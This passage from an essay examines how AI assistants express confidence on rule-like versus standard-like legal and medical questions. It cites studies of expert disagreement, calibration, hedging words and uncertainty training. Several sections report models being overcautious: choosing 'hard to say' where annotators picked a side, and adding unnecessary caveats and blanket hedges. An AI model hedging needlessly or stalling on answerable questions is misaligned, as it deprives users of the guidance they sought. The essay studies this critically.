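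A French study links confidence and expert disagreement more directly. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers could tell when a passage from a court decision applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two legally trained team members disagreed on 339 of the 1,015 items, and a third decided those. The classifiers made more mistakes on the disputed items but were no less confident. The best classifier's calibration error was 0.30 on those items and 0.15 on the rest.

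Floro and colleagues compare the disputed items to Hart's penumbra, and some fit. In one, a court found that a car business had not shown it was permanently without electricity. The annotators disagreed about whether the court was applying the article that lets one party withhold performance if the other's failure is "sufficiently serious", or only making a finding of fact. But another dispute was over whether the Civil Code or the consumer code governed a credit agreement, which is closer to a rule-like question. One annotator answered "yes" to 67% of all items and the other to 50%, so part of the disagreement came from how strictly each read the task.

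The calibration gap may be smaller on ordinary questions. Floro and colleagues used only items that OpenAI's o3 model had marked "yes", and more than half of those had a final label of "no". One person's tie-breaking vote decided the answer key on the disputed items, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may have been defensible answers.

Models can also be too cautious. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compares models with three human annotators on questions where the models could answer "hard to say". For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model chose "hard to say" and the annotator picked a side. Offering that option may have made the models more cautious than they would be with ordinary users, as may the "unknown" option in Wang and Chen's medical questions.

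### Why physicians disagree

HealthBench, a benchmark that tests AI models on health questions, has a much higher rate of disagreement than the human rights court. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 29,511 cases graded by 186 physicians. Each case has a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, such as whether the response asked for enough information. The physicians recorded whether the response met the criterion, and disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

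For part of the collection, a separate group of physicians had already labeled the kind of uncertainty in the user's question. Some questions lacked important context or had ambiguous wording, problems that more information could fix. Others were uncertain only because the medical knowledge itself is uncertain.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Graders disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
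| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Experts disagreed in 28% of cases where the question had missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases where it had no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement, meaning the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without it, were 0.39 and 0.15. The first figure is 2.55 times the second, calculated from unrounded figures. Genuine medical ambiguity made almost no difference to the odds.

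The doctors were grading a model's response, not answering the patient's question, so the result doesn't show whether medical ambiguity divides doctors over treatment. Two doctors who would treat the same patient differently because the trials are inconclusive could still agree that a response explaining both options was good, or that one promising a cure was bad. The result suggests, though only indirectly, that doctors may find it easier to agree on how an assistant should handle an uncertain question than on the answer. Of the seven groups of criteria, those on hedging had the least disagreement, at 19.2%, and those on seeking context had the most, at 30.0%.

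Borgohain and Mariathas also tested something closer to the difference between rules and standards. Three language models classified each criterion as factual, procedural or normative, meaning that it called for an evaluation. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with more normative wording, but a statistical model that included this wording and two measures of length explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. The test was crude because the language models often classified the criteria differently, with one labeling 91% normative and another 71%. Having so many normative criteria also left few factual ones for comparison.

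Even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case in ways the data could not predict. Some of it may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent, which the study could not measure because nobody graded the same case twice. In pathology, such inconsistency can be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Elmore and colleagues, who found 75% agreement among pathologists reading breast biopsies, but only 48% on atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. In a study by Jackson and colleagues, pathologists who saw the same atypia slide twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. A model should not lower its confidence just because a particular doctor might answer differently next month, unless it is forecasting that doctor's answer.

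### Wrong answers to rule-like questions

Rule-like questions can also have disputed answers. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores from a patient's notes. One of these scores, CURB-65, estimates the severity of pneumonia by adding a point for each of five criteria, such as being 65 or older. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 27% of the answers in the test key were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

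The creators of MedCalc-Bench had used GPT-4 to extract the facts from the notes, and it had made mistakes. Ye and colleagues had another model recalculate the scores five times, and kept an answer if at least four runs agreed. Three physicians then worked out the scores for 50 items on which the old and new answers differed most, with one physician per item. Their answers matched the original key on 20% of these items and the new answers on 74%. (The 20% is not the key's overall accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the items for their large differences.)

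The remaining gap of 26% shows that experts can still disagree considerably when the criteria are fixed. The notes might omit the time of a measurement, for example, or doctors might use different versions of a guideline. But most of these doubts can be resolved by steps such as finding the missing fact or checking which version applies.

Errors in the answer key also distort measurements of calibration. If a model answered every question correctly with 100% confidence, but the key was wrong on 27% of them, the model would appear overconfident by 27 percentage points. A researcher who then trained it to be less confident would make it underconfident in correct calculations.

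### A hidden answer that divides lawyers

Experts can disagree even when a question has a written answer. Arbel and Hoffman, in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), took three real contracts, hid a term in each and described a dispute that the term would settle. They asked lawyers, law students, members of the public and six AI models to choose among four outcomes.

| Group | Chose the outcome under the hidden term |
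|---|---|
| Members of the public (465) | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges (48) | 59% |
| Six AI models (20 runs each) | 88% |

Guessing would give 25%. The lawyers' lead over the public was not statistically significant.

The parties had agreed on an answer to each question and signed it, though a researcher who saw only the lawyers' answers might have taken the questions for borderline cases with no settled answer. If the models had lowered their confidence to 59%, the share of lawyers who were right, they would have been underconfident by about 29 points.

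One of the contracts was between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company. The tea company said it expected to need about 110,000 extra bottles, the manufacturer made them, and the tea company refused to take them. Many lawyers thought the tea company owed nothing without a signed purchase order. That was a sensible guess because the arrangement is common, but the hidden term also covered bottles made in response to a forecast. The lawyers did worse on this contract than people with no legal training, probably because they knew what such contracts usually contain.

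The models had the same weakness. Arbel and Hoffman tested them on 119 more contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, and the models were right 87% of the time. Accuracy was about 94% when the hidden term followed the usual legal or commercial default and about 60% when it didn't. These two figures are approximate because another model decided which terms were usual. An assistant that was 90% confident throughout would be badly overconfident on unusual terms, and it might have trouble identifying them because the unusual part is hidden.

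A legal gap may differ from a hidden term because, if the parties left something out when they could not agree on it, there is no shared intention to recover. Arbel and Hoffman call this a true gap and accept that their method provides little evidence about it. They believe such gaps are rarer than scholars have assumed, but their experiment can't show how rare, because every term they hid had been written into a contract. A written term may also leave clues elsewhere in the contract that a true gap would not. In a contract between a rapper and a booking agency, the hidden term gave the agency its commission even if the show did not take place. A section readers could see provided that a cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission."

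The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that expert disagreement does not prove a question has no answer. It does not settle the dispute between Dworkin and Hart, because what the parties wrote is a historical fact, and a borderline case may have no such fact to determine its answer.

### What agreement can hide

Agreement is good evidence only to the extent that people reach their answers independently. Lawyers who learned the same commercial defaults can make the same mistake about an unusual contract.

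AI models share even more of their training. All six models in the contract study missed the same five of the 119 contracts, and on two of these they all chose the same wrong answer. Their agreement was still informative, since they all chose the same answer on 89 contracts and were right on 87 of them. But most of those contracts probably contained ordinary terms, so it would be risky to be as confident about a contract with unusual terms.

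Models' shared errors can be a bigger problem on questions about the law itself. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so using better models does not necessarily make the errors more independent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that in the appeals cases that had divided the judges, the models agreed with one another more than with the court. This may be because the models had similar training or because the short case summaries favored one side.

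Repeating a question to the same model adds less information than the number of answers suggests. If n answers have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth roughly this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models voted 16 times on which version of a product would do better in a real trial. The correlation between votes was 0.34 to 0.51, so the 16 votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones. The task did not involve law, but the formula for this estimate also applies when one assistant answers "hobby" 20 times.

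Small panels of experts hide disagreement for a simpler reason. If the experts answer independently, this is how often everyone on a panel will agree:

| Split in the whole profession | Two experts | Three experts | Seven experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 25% | 2% |
| 70/30 | 58% | 37% | 8% |
| 90/10 | 82% | 73% | 48% |

Two experts will agree on half of the questions that divide their profession evenly. In HealthBench, 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so its 22.5% disagreement rate could arise if physicians were split about 87 to 13 on every case, or if they were split evenly on 45% of the cases and agreed on the rest. The correct confidence for an individual case would differ greatly between these two situations.

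How much disagreement a study finds also depends on which experts it consults. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists separately reviewed 50 cases from a cancer benchmark. One agreed with the answer key on all 50, and the other on 34. The second oncologist chose "insufficient information" for one of the ten cases that had that label in the key. The difference may partly reflect whether each oncologist followed the benchmark's strict definitions or normal clinical practice.

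Adding a third expert can produce a majority but may not explain why the experts disagree. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts scored how well descriptions of AI systems complied with European law, and on one item they gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. The 1 could be a mistake or the view of a third of the profession. The rate of agreement with the majority can also overstate how often experts agree with each other. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys graded parts of models' answers and agreed with the majority grade 83.4% of the time. With three people and a pass-or-fail grade, this figure cannot fall below 67%, because at least two must agree. If each attorney's own grade counted toward the majority, all three agreed on only about half of the items.

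Written reasons can make up for some of what a small panel misses. In the choice-of-law experiment, the judges' opinions revealed mistakes about residence that the vote counts did not show.

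## The case for and against different confidence

Measurements of how models and experts behave can't settle how an assistant should express confidence. Someone who thinks it should treat rule-like and standard-like questions differently can give three reasons: official decisions vary, the user may need to do something different next, and the user has an interest in seeing a choice that the assistant made for them. Only the variation in official decisions is a reason to state a lower confidence number.

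### Forecasts when decision-makers vary

A pony breeder who asks whether her farm is a hobby mostly wants to know what will happen if the IRS challenges her deduction. If 70% of the judges who might hear the case would call the farm a hobby, and she can't know which judge she will get, an accurate forecast is 70%. Nearly every official would reach the same result on the senior deduction, so that forecast could be close to 100%. A model that gave 98% for both would misinform the breeder.

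This argument applies only where decision-makers vary, and the judges in Strasbourg divided on only about 7% of their votes. It therefore justifies less extreme confidence on borderline cases but not on core ones. It also applies only to forecasts, so the assistant would have to make clear that its figure is not the chance that an answer is legally correct.

A critic might call the 70% figure for this farm falsely precise, because nobody has counted how judges would vote. But a rough figure labeled as an estimate is less misleading than a flat statement with no number, which readers tend to take as near-certain. The people in Cauble's survey who read the IRS's firm wording about medical trips were quite sure of an answer that the courts have left open.

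### What the user should do next

Doubt about the text and doubt about its application call for different next steps, and a small calculation shows how different. Let k be the chance that the model has the law right, and s the share of decision-makers who would reach its answer if it does. Assume that a model with the law wrong still gives the right answer half the time by luck. Its chance of matching the official decision is then

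k × s + (1 − k) × 0.5

Reading the legal text raises k to 1 but leaves s alone. The values of k and s below are invented.

| Question | k | s | Confidence before checking | Confidence after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 60 mph over a 45 mph limit? | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Does someone born on January 1, 1961 count as 65 for 2025? | 0.70 | 1.00 | 85% | 100% |
| Is it unreasonable to drive drunk past a school at 100 mph? | 0.99 | 0.99 | 98.5% | 99% |
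| Is the pony farm a hobby? | 0.95 | 0.70 | 69% | 70% |

Checking the IRS publication adds 15 points on the birthday question, but checking the regulation adds only one point on the farm question, so the breeder would do better to pay for an adviser's judgment.

Assistants that can search the web should read the publication themselves, so that the doubt about the birthday never reaches the user. This makes the difference between the two answers larger, because the doubt about the farm would remain after the search. A more serious difficulty is that a model may not be able to distinguish the two kinds of doubt. The French classifiers, for example, were no less confident on passages on which the annotators disagreed.

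### Choices hidden in a confident answer

In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalog, trying to comply with a law against books that depict "sex acts". Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call the Bible a classic borderline case because it has passages that gesture toward sex acts. A librarian who sees only the model's "yes" or "no" won't know that the case was borderline.

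They define ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people usually settle such terms. Their definition covers words with several separate meanings ("harmful" might mean physically or emotionally harmful) and vague words with one meaning but unclear edges, like "tall". The hobby test mostly raises the problem of vagueness.

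Gur-Arieh and colleagues have to explain why it is worse for models to settle ambiguous terms, since people and institutions do so all the time. They point out that a model applies its habits to an enormous number of users, and that people may treat a polished answer as final when they would only have considered a friend's opinion. Decisions by courts and agencies also have known authors, come with reasons and can usually be appealed. The paper sorts the possible harms by who or what is affected. A user may stop deliberating, or may never see the other interpretations and so adopt the model's values without noticing. Over time, a whole society may come to use a word more narrowly.

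Gur-Arieh and colleagues take their legal example from an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. The model answered yes without qualification and gave a tidy explanation, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. Most critics of using models this way worry that they are unreliable, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues question whether there was one correct answer for a reliable model to find. A judge would normally compare the competing definitions and publicly defend a choice among them, which the losing side could then challenge.

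Most users, however, want an answer rather than a discussion of what "landscaping" means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that models must often pick one interpretation to be useful, and that doing so is a concern only when it leads to one of the harms they list. Their paper is conceptual, so it gives examples of these harms without measuring how common they are. One example, the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, isn't a language model.

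The argument is also no reason to lower the assistant's confidence. An assistant could be 90% sure that a court would call the farm a hobby and still list the facts in the breeder's favor. An answer of just "60%" would leave out those facts, as would an answer of just "yes". On this argument, the breeder needs an explanation of why there are arguments on both sides, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call a brief map of the gray zone. This would be valuable even if Dworkin is right and her case has a correct answer, since she would still need the opposing arguments to dispute the assistant's conclusion.

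### Why the category should not set the number

Someone could accept all of this and still reject a policy of lowering confidence whenever a question contains a word like "reasonable", because confidence should follow the evidence on each question. In the table above, the model starts out less confident about the birthday question, which a rule governs, than about the drunk driver question, which a standard governs. It would be wrong to reverse that order just because of the type of law involved.

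A defender of the policy might reply that the category is still a useful starting point for a model that can't tell core cases from borderline ones. That depends on how many of the questions are borderline. Suppose decision-makers agree with the model's answer 98% of the time on core cases and 60% of the time on borderline ones, and that the model states 95% on every standard-like question. Its developer then takes 15 points off all of them. Each question's expected Brier score goes up by the square of the gap between the stated and the true probability, which gives these averages:

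| Borderline share of standard-like questions | Added error, stating 95% | Added error, stating 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| 28% | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.062 | 0.036 |

The discount helps only if more than about 28% of the questions are borderline. The Strasbourg votes suggest a much lower share, although people may bring assistants harder questions than that court receives, since they don't need help with easy cases like the drunk driver. A model that could recognize borderline questions, and state 60% confidence on those and 98% on the rest, would have no added error even if half of the questions were borderline. Developers would therefore gain more from teaching models to spot borderline cases than from choosing the right discount.

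### The cost of hedging

Hedging on every standard-like question would also make the hedges useless. If the breeder gets the same "this depends on the circumstances" as someone asking about the drunk driver, she learns nothing about her own risk. The tax system that flagged a missing fact in 80% of solvable cases had the same problem. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 list fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing" among the improvements in one update, so the company evidently regards both as faults.

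Some doubt can be productive. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Shiffrin's argument that a little legal "fog" can make even traffic safer. There is evidence that drivers slow down and have fewer accidents where towns have removed some of the more specific signs and markings, because they pay more attention to nearby cars and pedestrians. A driver can look at the road, but a taxpayer who is told only that the law is unclear has nothing equivalent to look at unless the assistant also points out which of her facts matter.

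### The value of consistency

Answering standard-like questions uniformly and firmly also has some advantages. If a landlord and a tenant both ask how much notice is reasonable and both hear 24 hours, they have less to fight about. Similar cases should get similar answers, and people can plan around a predictable standard. In its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks assistants to apply the same reasoning and standards across similar situations. Supporters of using models to interpret legal texts also argue that this would limit judges' discretion and their freedom to choose whichever dictionary suits them.

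But an assistant can be consistent without being certain. It could tell every breeder with the same facts that there is a 70% chance a court would call the farm a hobby.

A court's consistency also comes with safeguards that a model's answer lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe judges who decide cases on narrow grounds so that later courts can revisit the larger question. An assistant's answer could become a convention without that care. If enough landlords adopt 24 hours because assistants recommend it, a court may later find that 24 hours is customary and therefore reasonable. That might be a good result, but no accountable person would have chosen it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would therefore still worry if every model agreed, because the agreement would make an open question look settled.

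### What the figure should refer to

A middle position keeps the useful parts of both cases. The kind of question would change what the assistant's confidence figure refers to and how the assistant explains it. Standard-like questions would not automatically get a lower figure, and either kind could get 98%. On a rule-like question, the figure would be the chance that the assistant has the provision right and has applied it correctly. On a standard-like question, it would be the chance that a court or official would reach the stated outcome, and the assistant would add the reasons on each side.

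One drawback is that users may compare numbers that mean different things. Tax advisers avoid this by rating every position by its chance of success if challenged, and an assistant could do the same. This would barely change its confidence on rule-like questions, because officials nearly always agree about them, so the chance of being right almost equals the chance of winning. The assistant would then describe the difference between the two kinds of question only in its explanation.

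Another drawback is that the assistant has to classify the question first, and the wording can mislead it. The recent graduate's question about his MBA seemed standard-like, but a 2017 rule settled it. It seems safer for the assistant to explain where its doubt comes from than to label the question "standard". Many answers will need to cover both a fixed condition and a judgment.

### Two answers to the tax questions

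For the taxpayer born on January 1, 1961, an assistant working from memory could write:

> Yes, you can probably deduct the extra $6,000 on your 2025 return. You need to be 65 by December 31, 2025, and your birthday is a day later, but I'm about 85% sure the IRS counts people as 65 on the day before their birthday. You can check this in IRS Publication 501 for 2025 by finding the date you must have been born before. If it's January 2, 1961, you qualify. Your income isn't a problem, because the deduction only starts to shrink above $75,000 for a single person.

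If the assistant can open Publication 501, it should do so and replace all the doubt with a plain yes and the reason.

Now suppose that the pony breeder is a nurse who has lost money on the ponies for six years. An assistant could tell her:

> If the IRS challenged your deduction, I'd put the chance at about 70% that a court would call the ponies a hobby, and then you couldn't deduct your expenses. Horse breeders get the benefit of the doubt if they made a profit in at least two of the last seven years. You didn't, so a judge would weigh nine factors, with no fixed formula. Your losses, your salary and your shoebox of receipts count against you. It helps that you spend 20 hours a week on the ponies, follow a professional breeder's advice and sold the line that wasn't making money. Judges could reasonably weigh these differently, and I'd guess three in ten would side with you, but I haven't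 seen a count. Cattle ranchers have both won and lost under this test, on different facts. Proper accounts and a written plan would help you in future years. Before claiming this year's losses, I'd ask a tax adviser whether your case is strong enough to protect you from a penalty.

This answer deals with the fixed condition before the judgment and ties the 70% to a specific event. Its weakest part is the estimate of how judges would divide. Models have often failed to detect disagreement among experts, so the estimate could easily be wrong, and the answer presents it as a guess. The list of factors is probably more reliable, if Arbel's findings about lay judgments carry over to tax.

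### What hedging words convey

Both answers include numbers as well as words like "probably". Words alone would be a poor guide, partly because a model may use the same word at different levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 collections of questions. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was unsure. To estimate the model's confidence in a sentence, they generated more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They defined the meaning of a phrase such as "it is likely", for each model and task, as the average confidence across all the sentences containing it.

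Each model's hedges were fairly consistent within a task. The average confidence for each hedge differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one task to another, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 points to 26. Someone who had learned how confident GPT-5 is when it uses "likely" on one task could badly misjudge its confidence on another.

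Different hedges also meant much the same thing. Most models kept their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without hedges, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A user can probably learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

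Even a perfectly faithful hedge would not show how judges divide on a standard-like question. Liu and Cohan measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers, so from a hedge that matched that confidence, the breeder would learn only how steady the model's answer is. GPT-5's repeated answers agreed perfectly on the choice-of-law question that divided the judges.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared how much models hedged with whether their answers were correct. The table gives some of their results on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. Each score is the chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

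| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

With an ordinary prompt of the kind most users would write, the hedges of GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick gave no information about which answers were right. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge helped a great deal, but GPT-5 did much better when it stated its confidence as a number. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may differ. Still, a developer would have to find out which way of expressing confidence works for a given model.

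Readers also vary in how they interpret the same wording. Tao and colleagues note that someone could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70% confidence. That 40-point difference is larger than the gap between the two sample answers.

### Training models to state uncertainty

Developers can also train models to express confidence more accurately. Tao, Yeh and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3-8B. They measured how much its answers to 200 questions varied, matched each question with sentences expressing the appropriate level of doubt, and trained it on the resulting 8,000 pairs. With an ordinary prompt, its score on a different set of factual questions rose from 0.50 to 0.73.

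Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used rewards instead of examples. The model gave an answer and a confidence p. A right answer earned 2p − p², and a wrong one cost p². If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

The reward is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. At that point the reward is q², so finding better answers also increases the reward.

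Training cut the model's expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its wrong answers that it gave with strong confidence (above 70%) fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Guo and colleagues tested their reward only on factual questions. It could also work on standard-like questions if developers graded each answer against a randomly chosen expert's opinion instead of the majority view.

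In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable, so that another program could decide whether to look up more information. The program requested lookups for 576 of the trained model's 653 wrong answers, compared with 128 of the original model's 848. The birthday question needs this kind of lookup, but for the farm question a lookup would mostly return the nine factors that the model already had. The researchers describe the effect as exposing factual failures more than resolving ambiguity.

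### Questions without a consensus

Whether a model's answer indicates that people disagree depends on the model's task. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions on which people have no consensus. One resembles a question about legal causation. Joe stops to help an injured stranger and is late to collect his son, so a neighbor drives the boy home, and a drunk driver hits the neighbor's car. Did Joe cause his son's injury? When a collection of questions included records of human answers, the researchers generally kept only those on which no answer had more than 70% support.

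The models were fairly neutral when they answered such questions directly and could choose "debatable". But in an early trial without that option, GPT-4o often picked a side. The models also took sides much more often when Radharapu and colleagues had them score two opposing answers or judge a debate.

The scoring result matters because developers use AI judges to train other models. If a judge regularly scores one side of an open question higher, the model it trains may learn to present that side as the answer, though the study did not test this.

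Neutrality isn't quite the right goal for legal standards either. If judges would split 70 to 30 on the pony farm, an answer of "debatable" leaves out that split, which is the most useful information the assistant has. A researcher could ask models to estimate the split and compare their estimates with the human votes, instead of counting how often the models decline to take a side.

### How users respond

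An accurate expression of doubt helps only if people act on it. Tao, Yeh and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025) in which an AI system's apparent confidence affected how much people relied on it. They report that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve users' trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Reliability matters because people who follow a model's tone will doubt good answers and trust bad ones if its hedges are unrelated to its mistakes.

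These findings support matching confidence to the question, but they don't show that users can distinguish one kind of doubt from another. Cauble's survey gives some reason for caution, since people misunderstood an IRS question meant to warn them about an exception. Researchers could test the two sample answers in a similar way by showing some people the full answers and others only "yes, 85%" and "hobby, 70%", then recording who checks the publication and who seeks advice. The explanations would be worth their extra length if they helped more people choose the right next step.

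### What developers ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI already distinguishes between factual and moral questions. On factual questions, the assistant should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should generally give context without taking a stance, except on fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery. Where there are several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones, giving each attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. Where no valid opposing view exists, it should avoid "false neutrality" and answer plainly, for example by saying yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

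Under this approach, the assistant would answer the drunk driver and senior deduction questions plainly. The instruction about proportion best fits the pony farm, which is neither a purely factual question nor a moral one. But how widely a view is accepted may not match how well the evidence supports it, and the instruction does not specify which should count for more when they differ.

According to its release notes, OpenAI revised the document in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and to add a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the document to a constitution that needs case law. The Spec uses fixed rules for some matters and lists of considerations for gray areas, much as legislators use both rules and standards. OpenAI names "communicating uncertainty well"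 among the skills that explicit rules may never fully capture, and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

Anthropic also trains its Claude models with written principles, known as a constitution. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues, who had a panel of AI judges apply these principles to various scenarios. The judges disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85% of the scenarios. He and colleagues propose refining the principles until such disagreement disappears. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people also disagree about what benefits humanity, so tighter wording would hide a real choice.

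The same difficulty arises in checking whether models comply. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts, using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on some important points, including regulated advice. A judge deciding whether legal advice was cautious enough is applying a standard, so part of GPT-4.1's 21-point shortfall may reflect how the judge interpreted that standard.
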